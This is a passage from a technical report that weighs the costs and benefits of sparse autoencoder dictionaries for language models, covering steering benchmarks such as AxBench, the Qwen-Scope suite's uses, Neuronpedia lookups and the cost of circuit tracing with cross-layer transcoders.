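If the training texts were the only cost of a supervised vector, p would be under $0.01. The first Gemma Scope suite, at an estimated $110,000, would then break even only after replacing more than 11 million vectors, even if looking up a latent were free. A single dictionary, at an estimated $640, would have to replace more than 64,000. The true p is higher because it also includes the GPU time to train each vector and choose its strength.

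A prompt requires no training, so if it produces the behaviour a researcher wants, p is close to zero and steering alone can never justify the upfront effort of training a dictionary.

Steering vectors take less compute to run than prompts, but AxBench's lead author, Zhengxuan Wu, argues in the 2025 Stanford blog post *On representation steering* that the difference rarely matters. For a typical 7-billion-parameter model with a context of 4,096 tokens, a vector adds about 0.02% to the memory used for the context, and a 100-token prompt adds about 2.5%. Once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation.

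Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. This objection matters to a researcher who wants to know what a latent represents, because prompting provides no evidence about that, but not to someone who only wants the model to mention a concept.

Prompting is also less reliable for suppressing a behaviour, because a user can write a jailbreak that overrides the instruction. Wu reports in a post that RePS, a later method for training steering vectors, resists jailbreaks that defeat suppression prompts. This supports changing activations directly, but it applies to a vector trained for one concept as much as to a latent.

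### Why a correct description can fail

A latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, but steering depends on the effect of amplifying it, and the two may not match. For example, when a language model represents the word "primary", later layers can use this to predict "school" as the next token. Amplifying the latent for "primary" may therefore produce "school" instead.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found such a latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B. It was active on "primary", but moderate amplification had no clear effect on the topic, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 promoted "hair" without being active on that word. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model continue a story with a girl whose hair was a mess.

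Arad and colleagues call these input features and output features, and they measure both roles. They first normalise a latent's decoder direction d_i and multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each token. They then list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They then find the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions and calculate

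P = (1 − r / |V|) × p(token)

Here r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p(token) is the token's predicted probability. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. Computing it requires no labels and only one run of the model per latent.

The team scored 100 random latents in each layer of both models. Latents in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both, so a researcher who picks latents by what activates them will often pick ones that steer poorly.

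Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a language-model agent that describes what activates a latent and what the latent promotes, then tests and revises those descriptions for up to ten rounds. For example, they describe a latent that is active on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". Among latents for which the agent found reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs, 70.7% had inputs and outputs with different meanings, so a single label would mislead someone about most of these latents.

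### Filtering out latents that steer poorly

Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered latents beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and came close to it at layer 20. But even before filtering, the latents scored higher than AxBench had reported, and at layer 31 this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain over AxBench's figure. Arad and colleagues suggest they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language model rating the replies is inconsistent.

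Filtering also removes concepts from the test. In the team's sample, a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the latents. The filtered SAE's average therefore covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods are averaged over the whole list. Someone who needs an excluded concept must train a vector for it. If 40% of lookups succeed, the invented example from the start of the report (F = $60,000, m = $10 and p = $130) breaks even at about 1,429 questions instead of 500.

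Liu and colleagues report that their agent, which searches more carefully, chose better latents for AxBench than the output score did, but it used an average of 758,000 language-model tokens per latent. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is about 76 cents, more than 75 times the cost of AxBench's training texts for one concept.

### The reply of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the latents' descriptions were poor. They replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A post about a baseball game might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

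For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent was active. If the share exceeded a threshold τ, the latent counted as predicting the tag. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and scored each pair of latent and tag by its best value of

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP counts correct predictions, FP false alarms and FN missed posts. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is, so that scores are comparable across tags. The researchers then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

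They also set the steering strength differently. They say AxBench used the same value for all latents, whereas they chose one for each pair. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, which requires 400 replies, and used separate replies to choose the strength and to measure the score.

They tested this procedure at layers 17 and 32 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA and well above difference of means. The latents still scored below prompting, the simplest baseline, so the claim in the paper's title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" does not hold for prompting. The same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with another group's public dictionaries.

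Better labels explain some of the improvement. With the old descriptions, steering with random latents produced the intended concept much less often than prompting did, and the new tags mostly closed this gap. Selection also helped, since latents chosen by the procedure steered better than random ones even when both kept their old descriptions. Removing the output score made little difference, although Arad and colleagues had found the score useful.

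The new test is also easier in one respect. In AxBench, each method has to steer towards a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and tested the 50 pairs that matched best. Their results show that some latents steer well, but a researcher who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because short tags are easier to understand than the old descriptions.

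Part of the remaining error may come from the judge. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent labelled "ornithology", the model described Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge scored the reply 0 on including the concept. In a small trial, students tended to rate some replies more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear bias towards any method.

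### What selection adds to the marginal cost

This procedure chooses the latents using labels, which forum users had already supplied. For a concept without a suitable tag, a researcher would have to find and label at least 50 positive posts, plus negative ones. That removes much of the reason to use a dictionary, since its main advantage was needing fewer labels.

Selecting a latent also takes compute. Jørgensen and Hansen report that, for most forums, the whole experiment ran within 24 hours on one server with H100 GPUs. If the server had eight GPUs at the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a full day would cost $480, or $9.60 for each of 50 pairs. This includes the search for the best strength, which a supervised vector would also need. The comparison is therefore between the cost of selecting a latent and the cost of training a vector, and both now require labelled texts. Unless selection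 is cheaper, m is no lower than p and the dictionary never breaks even on steering.

### Training thousands of supervised directions at once

A team can also build a reusable set of directions without an SAE. Wu and colleagues call this supervised dictionary learning. They took about 16,000 concepts from existing labels, generated texts for each concept and trained a direction for it on those texts. They stored the directions as a matrix so that they could read every concept with one multiplication. They released such sets for ReFT-r1 and difference of means.

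The text for 16,000 concepts costs less than $160 at AxBench's rate, before GPU time. The earlier estimate for an SAE with 131,072 latents was about $330, including the computation to generate its activations. A set of supervised vectors is therefore not obviously more expensive than an SAE for the same layer, and ReFT-r1 steered more than three times as well as SAEs did on the 9B model at layer 20.

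Users can treat the resulting set of directions much like an ordinary dictionary. pyvene's *gemma-reft-r1-9b-it-res*, the page hosting the set for Gemma 2 9B, describes it as a drop-in replacement for SAEs and labels every direction. Neuronpedia (2025), a public website for browsing dictionaries, has a page for each direction. Direction 958, for example, has the label "structured data or code snippets" and a suggested steering strength of 54.5.

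Supervised training starts with a label and finds a direction to match it, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the direction means. But a supervised set contains only the concepts on its list, so it can't reveal an unexpected one the way the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet revealed internal conflict. AxBench drew its list from the latents of an SAE that Google had already trained, although a team could write a list without a dictionary.

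Preparing thousands of directions in advance also wastes money on the ones nobody uses. If people use only 160 of the 16,000, the text costs up to $1 per direction used, compared with under a cent per vector trained on request. The advantage is that a user can try a listed concept immediately. HyperSteer, a later entry on Stanford NLP's leaderboard, generates steering vectors on request and scored 1.091 at layer 20 of the 9B model, slightly above prompting.

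## Qwen-Scope: one set of dictionaries used for many development tasks

AxBench tested dictionaries only on steering and concept detection. A dictionary that loses to simpler methods on both could still be worth training if a developer uses it for many other jobs. Alibaba's Qwen team makes this case in *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on a public suite of SAEs released in May 2026. The paper describes six uses for the SAEs, from steering to reinforcement learning.

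### What Qwen released

| Model | Type | Layers | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Base | 28 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 36 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base | 48 | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base | 24 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Base | 32 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Chat | 64 | 81,920 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Base | 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 |

The two models with "A3B" in their names are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3 billion parameters per token. The suite has 544 dictionaries in 14 groups, two groups per model. Each group covers every layer of its model at one width and sparsity level (50 or 100 active latents per token).

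All the Qwen-Scope dictionaries cover the residual stream. Researchers studying another part of the model need a different dictionary, such as *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, which covers the MLP output at one layer. Six of the seven models are base models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a second suite for Qwen3 chat models. On its page for one of the groups, Qwen says that using a base model's dictionaries on later versions of the same model is reasonable in most situations, but it gives no measurements there.

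The Qwen team does not disclose how many tokens or how much compute it used to train the dictionaries. It reports that it trained them on the company's own pretraining data and that an extra loss term kept the number of dead latents negligible in almost all of them.

The dictionaries have about 253 billion weights in total. If Qwen trained each one on 8 billion tokens, as Google did for its mid-width dictionaries, training the suite took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, including the compute to run the models. That is about a fifth of the estimate for the first Gemma Scope suite, and would cost about $23,000 at the same assumed GPU price. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

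Four of the six uses need only one or a few directions, so a probe or steering vector made for the task could compete with the dictionary. The other two, comparing benchmarks and choosing topics for training data, need thousands of latents at once.

### Removing Chinese from an English reply

When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the latents by their activity on the reply and found a highly active one for Chinese text. Subtracting its direction during generation removed the Chinese. In a second example, amplifying a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. The paper reports no success rate for either kind of steering and no comparison with another method.

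*SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, provides more evidence. It examines replies in which five models unexpectedly switched to Chinese. On average, the value of the Chinese latent rose over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting that latent's direction at the last token before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English latent's direction had little effect. However, this required knowing in advance where each switch would occur, which a company steering a live model would not know.

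For this task, a developer could also subtract the mean activation on English text from the mean on Chinese text, or tell the model to answer in English. Neither paper tested these alternatives for steering.

### Classifying toxic text with a few latents

Toxicity classification allows the most direct comparison with probes. The team used a public set of toxic and clean texts in 13 languages, with about 5,000 texts per language. They used 4,000 to choose latents and 1,000 to test them, with equal numbers of toxic and clean texts in both parts. For each latent i they calculated

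Δ_i = (share of toxic texts in which i is active) − (share of clean texts in which i is active)

A latent counts as active in a text if it is active on at least one token. The team took up to ten latents with the largest Δ_i at a layer and flagged a text as toxic if any of them was active in it. This rule has no weights to fit, but it needs labels to choose the latents.

On English, the F1 exceeded 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, while flagging every text would score 0.67 on a balanced test set. These results are slightly optimistic because the layer was chosen for its performance on the test texts. A developer can choose a layer without the test texts by taking the one with the largest Δ_i, which was usually the best layer or close to it. On languages where no single layer worked well, combining the best latent from each of several layers often helped.

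When the team then cut the number of texts used to choose latents to 10% of the original, the classifier kept about 99% of its performance, averaged over the 13 languages. The 10% is about 400 texts per language if both classes shrank equally.

Latents chosen on English text transferred well to several European languages, including Russian and French, and less well to Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model. When the team chose latents separately for each language, the lists overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. A developer could therefore start with the English latents and would need labeled texts in the new language only to test whether the latents work there.

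The team did not train a linear probe on the same texts. *Qwen-Scope* gives the small number of labels as a reason to use latents instead of training a classifier, but this holds only if a classifier needs more labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage for SAE probes at any training size, and Tsatsos trained harm probes on 450 prompts. If a probe does equally well with the same 400 texts, the dictionary saves nothing on labels, which would cost $80 per language for either method at the price assumed for Gemma Scope.

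The team also argues that a developer can trace each flag to a particular latent, layer and token. A linear probe applied to every token can also show where its score is high, but it doesn't split the evidence into separate latents with their own descriptions.

Running this classifier takes more compute than running a probe, because Qwen's dictionaries are top-k SAEs and the full encoder has to run at each layer. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier that combines five layers would need about 1.3 billion multiplications per token, roughly a sixth of what the model uses.

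### A probe on the same collection of texts

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, did include probes. They used five languages from the same toxicity collection and Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. In their main method, they summed each latent's activity over all tokens, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting values for all the latents.

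| Method | F1 when trained and tested on the same language |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on all latents | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| A few latents with the largest mean difference | 0.75 to 0.80 |

The ranges cover different amounts of training data. The comparison favours the dictionary because its latents contain information from the whole text, while the probe receives only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues had identified the same advantage in Anthropic's test.

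Choosing a few latents, the method most like Qwen's, scored below even this limited probe. But Gallifant and colleagues also report that using a few latents gave a higher average F1 than using all of them when the average included classifiers trained on one language and tested on another. Training on English and testing on another language lowered F1 by 15% to 20%, yet translating the texts into English first did not beat training on the original language. Since the models, dictionaries and rules differ, these results don't establish how a probe would have done on Qwen3.

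### Finetuning a model to stay in one language

Steering has to run every time the model generates text. Deng and colleagues therefore used latents to change the model itself. They first ranked each latent by its mean activity on text in the unwanted language minus its mean activity on text in other languages. During finetuning on example replies, they added a penalty whenever the chosen latents were too active on text in a different language:

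L = L_text + λ · mean over x of Σ_s ReLU(f_s(x) − α_j)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second term sums over the chosen latents s. f_s(x) is the encoder's output for latent s before negative values are set to zero, and α_j is that latent's average value on text in language j, the language of the reply. A latent for Chinese therefore adds to the loss on a Thai reply only when it exceeds its usual level on Thai text.

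This experiment had stronger baselines than the other uses. One was ordinary finetuning. Another added reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language. The last penalised the probability of tokens from the unwanted language directly, without a dictionary. These are the percentages of replies that switched to Chinese, with the larger of two training sets:

| Model | Ordinary finetuning | With reinforcement learning | With token penalty | With latent penalty |
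|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Across Chinese, Russian and Korean, the latent penalty more than halved switching in 23 of 30 comparisons with ordinary finetuning. On Qwen3-8B, the latent penalty was only slightly better than the token penalty for Chinese. Some scores on general benchmarks rose and others fell. For example, Qwen3-8B lost about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on the smaller Chinese set.

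Deng and colleagues did not try the same loss with a direction made without an SAE. The loss would work with any direction, including a difference of means between languages, which could be computed from the texts they used to rank the latents. The results therefore support penalising activations during training, but don't show whether an SAE finds better directions for this. Penalising several latents at several layers worked better than penalising one, so a fair test would also use a non-SAE vector at each layer.

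Public dictionaries reduced the up-front training this work required, because the researchers could use existing ones for the Gemma and Llama models and had to train their own only for Qwen3.

### Generating bad examples for reinforcement learning

Language models sometimes repeat the same text endlessly. Reinforcement learning samples several of a model's replies to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Endless repetition is rare, so few of the sampled replies contain it and the model gets little training against it.

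The Qwen team collected replies that had fallen into a loop, compared each repeated token's first and last occurrence, and labelled the latents whose activity rose most as repetition latents. Amplifying these latents made normal replies repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition. The team had penalised the language latents, but decided not to do the same with the repetition latents because they were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as restating a question on request.

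The Qwen-Scope team first tried steering the model to produce better replies, but steering could not make it solve problems that need several precise steps, and it risked making the text less fluent. They instead used the latents to produce failures on purpose, since poor fluency does no harm in an example the model learns to avoid. In each group of replies to a prompt, the model wrote all but one normally and the last one while steered towards repetition. Training then taught the model to avoid replies like the steered one.

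Reinforcement learning with the steered replies reduced repetition to a very low level in all three Qwen3 models tested, measured on about 10,000 held-out prompts. The same training without those replies reduced it only modestly. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With the steered replies, the 30B model scored 82.40 on mathematics problems in several languages, compared with 77.64 without them, but it scored about one point lower on following instructions.

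This comparison shows that the added examples help, but not that a dictionary was the best way to make them. A developer could compute a steering vector from the same replies by subtracting the activations at each token's first occurrence from those at its last. They could also prompt the model to repeat itself, or write a script that copies a sentence many times. The team reports no test of these alternatives.

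### Comparing benchmarks without running many models

To find out whether a benchmark contains more questions than it needs, developers normally test many models on it and check whether a smaller set of questions ranks them in the same order. *Qwen-Scope* describes a substitute that runs only one model. The team recorded which latents were active at the last token of each question, and called the combined list for a benchmark D its footprint, F(D). If c_n is the average share of the footprint that n random questions activate, and N is the number of questions, then

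redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / |F(D)|

The score is high when a few questions activate most of the footprint and when the footprint is small relative to the number of questions. Across 17 benchmarks, the score had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured from the results of 26 partly trained models.

Benchmark size may explain some of this correlation. A tenth of a large benchmark usually ranks models more reliably than a tenth of a small one, and a large benchmark has more questions that could activate the same latents. The team notes that SuperGPQA, with 26,529 questions, has low redundancy and that GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, is more redundant than some larger benchmarks. But they don't report how well size alone or a comparison of the questions' text would have predicted redundancy.

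The team also used footprints to compare benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of GSM8K's latents, while GSM8K activated 10% of MATH's. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, footprint overlap correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of models' scores, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability. The team suggests that developers who use MATH can safely drop GSM8K, although 37% of GSM8K's latents were not active on MATH.

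A set of probes could not easily replace the dictionary here, because someone would first have to list all the abilities that benchmarks might test. The realistic alternatives are to group questions by their text or raw activations, or to use a dictionary with random weights. A random encoder also produces similar lists of active latents for similar activations, and Korznikov and colleagues showed how well such dictionaries can do on other tests. The team did not report these comparisons either. Such comparisons are feasible, since *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compares its own dictionary-based search for gaps with several other methods.

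### Choosing topics for safety data

The Qwen team also used a dictionary to find situations that a set of safety examples had missed. The dictionary had about 65,000 latents at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, each with a written description, and a language model rated how relevant each description was to safety. The team then looked for relevant latents that no existing example activated, had language models write requests and replies based on those latents' descriptions, and kept only requests that activated the intended latent.

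The new examples activated 99.74% of the target latents, but the team had selected them for that purpose, so this mostly confirms that the procedure worked as designed. *Less is Enough* (2026), which proposes a related method, proves that an SAE measures coverage of latents exactly, while clusters of ordinary activations only approximate it. But the proof defines coverage in terms of SAE latents, so it isn't evidence that covering them produces a better model.

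The finetuned model's behaviour is a more useful test:

| Safety examples used in finetuning | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 on random safety topics | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 chosen with latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

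Choosing topics with latents nearly matched the accuracy of a dataset 15 times as large. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than with random topics. On these figures, a developer who mainly wants to stop attacks would prefer random topics. The team did not test topics chosen by clustering, or by asking a language model to list what the existing examples lacked.

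### What each use still required

| Use | Latents needed | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Chinese from a reply | One | A faulty reply; choosing a steering strength |
| Classifying toxic text | One to ten | Labelled texts in each language; choosing layers; testing |
| Finetuning against language mixing | A few per layer | Texts sorted by language; choosing layers and penalty strength; a finetuning run |
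| Reinforcement learning against repetition | A few | Collecting looping replies; steering tests; a training run |
| Comparing benchmarks | The whole dictionary | Running every question through one model; checking against the scores of 26 models |
| Choosing safety topics | Thousands | Descriptions and ratings of latents; writing and filtering examples; a finetuning run |

The four uses that involved only a few latents all started from examples of the behaviour, which could also have produced a probe or a steering vector, so the dictionary saved little work. It contributed most to the last two uses, where a developer needs a long list of concepts and has no labels for them. Even there, checking the results took far more effort than looking up the latents.

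If the suite cost $23,000 in compute, it would break even after about 130 questions, assuming the same saving of $180 per question as for Gemma Scope. Toxicity classification in 13 languages would count as 13 questions only if labels for latents cost $180 less per language than labels for probes, which nobody has shown.

The experiments also used only part of the suite. Of the 544 dictionaries, 320 belong to Qwen3.5 models, and the paper names no Qwen3.5 model in any of its experiments. Training those 320 will be worthwhile only if other people use them to answer their own questions. Neuronpedia has a page for the layer 31 dictionary of Qwen3.5-27B, and Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists that model's dictionaries by layer for use with a shared software library. A 2026 copy of Qwen's page for one group of Qwen3.5-2B dictionaries shows 168 downloads in the previous month. The page also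 prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, so a company that wants to steer a commercial product would need to check whether it may use the dictionaries.

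## Neuronpedia and Circuit Tracer: public tools built on shared dictionaries

A researcher who downloads Google's or Qwen's dictionaries still needs a GPU to run them and software to search them. Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, provides both. In October 2026 it held over five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data for 40 models, and users could search 50 million latents and other vectors. Those vectors include both Gemma Scope suites, Qwen-Scope, AxBench's supervised directions and many smaller sets.

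### One lookup on Neuronpedia

A researcher who wants to know whether Gemma 2 9B has a latent for places in Italy can search Neuronpedia in two ways. They can type "Italy" to find latents whose written descriptions have a similar meaning, or they can enter a sentence about Rome or Naples, which the site runs through the model to find the latents that respond most. Entering a sentence would work better here, because the best latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found for Italian places had a description about names of researchers, so a search for "Italy" would probably miss it.

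Each latent has its own page, which shows the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes most, and how often it activates. Researchers can type new sentences, such as one about Venice and one about Vienna, and see where the latent activates. They can also use the latent to steer the model, choosing the strength and the random seed. Every page has a permanent link, and users can collect pages in lists, so a colleague can check the same evidence.

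Users can also do all of this through Neuronpedia's API, which opened in March 2024. Neuronpedia offers Python and TypeScript libraries for it, so a script can look up thousands of latents.

But a few sentences about Venice don't show how often the latent misses Italian places. The researcher still needs labelled texts to measure that, so the $20 that the Gemma Scope estimate assumed for checking a latent still applies.

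### What sharing saves and what it spreads

Sharing a dictionary saves other research groups the cost of describing its latents as well as the cost of training it. If describing one latent takes a language model 2,000 tokens, at the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, describing 50 million latents costs $100,000, nearly as much as the estimated compute cost of the first Gemma Scope suite.

Hosting costs much less. Storing five terabytes would cost about $100 a month at the price assumed earlier, while renting a single GPU around the clock would cost $1,800, so running models for visitors probably costs more than storing the data. Neuronpedia's supporters, including Anthropic, Decode Research and grant-makers such as Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, pay for hosting.

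The descriptions are often inaccurate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how well descriptions predict activity, in which SAE latents scored 0.782 on average, where 1 is perfect. Korznikov and colleagues later tested this too.

Everyone who looks up a latent on a shared site sees the same description, so one mistake can mislead many people. Two groups that rely on the same mistaken description may appear to confirm each other's results. A mistake in a probe's labels usually affects only one project, unless the labels come from a public dataset. Neuronpedia users can check a description by reading the examples and testing new text, but this makes each lookup slower.

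### From active latents to a map of the computation

A lookup shows which latents are active but not how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method for this that Anthropic developed. They first train a cross-layer transcoder for the model. At layer ℓ, it computes its latents' activity from the residual stream x and then estimates the MLP's output y from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

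a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

The best replacement model for an 18-layer research model used these estimates in place of the MLP outputs and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

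A replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may get there by different steps. The direct effect of an active latent s on a later latent t is now

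A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between them. Adding up all the effects on t gives its value before the threshold is applied:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

An attribution graph maps these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens, and its edges are the values A(s→t).

Neuronpedia has a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas activate first, followed by latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin. A probe for Texas could show that the model represents the state, but the graph also indicates that the model uses that representation to find the capital.

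Such a graph is still a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing a latent's activity and checking whether the other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

### The fixed cost of circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that the GPUs run at half their maximum speed. Two other groups have released transcoders with enough detail for a rough estimate. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance trained one for Qwen3-8B-Base (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026), and BluelightAI's *Introducing Cross-Layer Transcoders for Qwen3* presents transcoders for Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

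| Model | Latents | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | $525 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | $9,610 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 3.2 billion | About 4,900 | About $12,300 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 573,000 | 750 million | About 57 | About $140 |

The estimate for Qwen3-8B-Base is based on the 0.355 seconds per training step that Zhuo and colleagues measured on 128 GPUs, and on an assumed 8,192 tokens per step. The estimate for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is based on the 6NT rule, applied to about 18 billion transcoder weights, and on the GPU speed assumed for Gemma Scope.

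The same rule gives about 1,250 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B-Base, a quarter of the total calculated from measured step times. Moving data between GPUs and reading the weights from memory slow training, so the other three figures in the table may also be too low. Zhuo and colleagues reduced the time per step from 1.025 seconds by sending and decoding only the active latents. Without this change, the run would have cost about $35,600.

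Failed training runs add to the cost. With JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues used, the developer sets a penalty and learns how many latents are active only when training ends. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active latents per token but got 452, and 41.2% of the latents were dead. They recommend fixing the total number of active latents per token and letting the transcoder divide them among the layers. This method left 3.2% of the latents dead, and developers who use it don't have to search repeatedly for the right penalty.

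Storage can also cost more than training. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report that storing activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes for a billion tokens. At $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost $2,600 a month, five times the estimated compute cost for Gemma 2 2B. Most researchers instead keep a small buffer of activations and constantly refill it, which mixes the training data less thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that leaving out the mixing made results significantly worse, but the review found little effect on the finished transcoder.

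A developer can reduce the fixed cost by training a separate transcoder for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs for the same number of weights, but that the difference was not dramatic. Training single-layer transcoders also takes less memory, because a developer can train a few layers at a time.

### The marginal cost of each graph

Computing a graph requires one backward pass through the model for each active latent, which traces influence from that latent to earlier ones. About a hundred latents are active per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens needs about 2,000 passes. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this takes

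2,000 × 2 × (2 × 10⁹) × 20 = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

At the assumed GPU speed, that is less than half a second. GPUs are inefficient on short prompts, but even at a hundredth of that speed the graph would cost about 3 cents. A prompt with ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute, because it has more active latents and each pass takes longer. To save compute, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and trace only the latents with the most influence.

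The full graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. With the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while keeping the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so someone must still read the latents' examples, group similar latents, follow the main paths and test them.

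Reading a graph makes up nearly all of its marginal cost. An hour of reading, at the $100 assumed earlier, costs over 3,000 times as much as computing the graph. By these figures, reading six graphs costs more than training the transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, and reading 97 costs more than training the one for Gemma 2 9B. The fixed cost matters less for circuit tracing than for looking up latents, because each graph takes much more work than a lookup.

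### How much of the computation a graph explains

A graph can't explain the part of the computation that passes through errors. To measure this part, Zhuo and colleagues used a score introduced by Ameisen and colleagues. They ignore whether each effect is positive or negative, and scale the effects on each node so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix Â. The total influence through paths of any length is

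B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through latents alone. The best ByteDance transcoder scored 0.617 on 100 prompts, and the other 38% of the influence came from errors, which nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say errors prevent them in many cases from tracing the important parts of a computation.

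The method also holds attention patterns constant, so a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. The OpenMOSS team has added a second kind of dictionary for attention, and Neuronpedia can compute graphs that use it for Qwen3-1.7B. Training the attention dictionary adds to the fixed cost.

A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a form of trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs instead show many separate latents for particular combinations of numbers. A researcher who wants the general method has to compare graphs for many prompts, which multiplies the work needed for each new question.

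### The Circuit Tracer library

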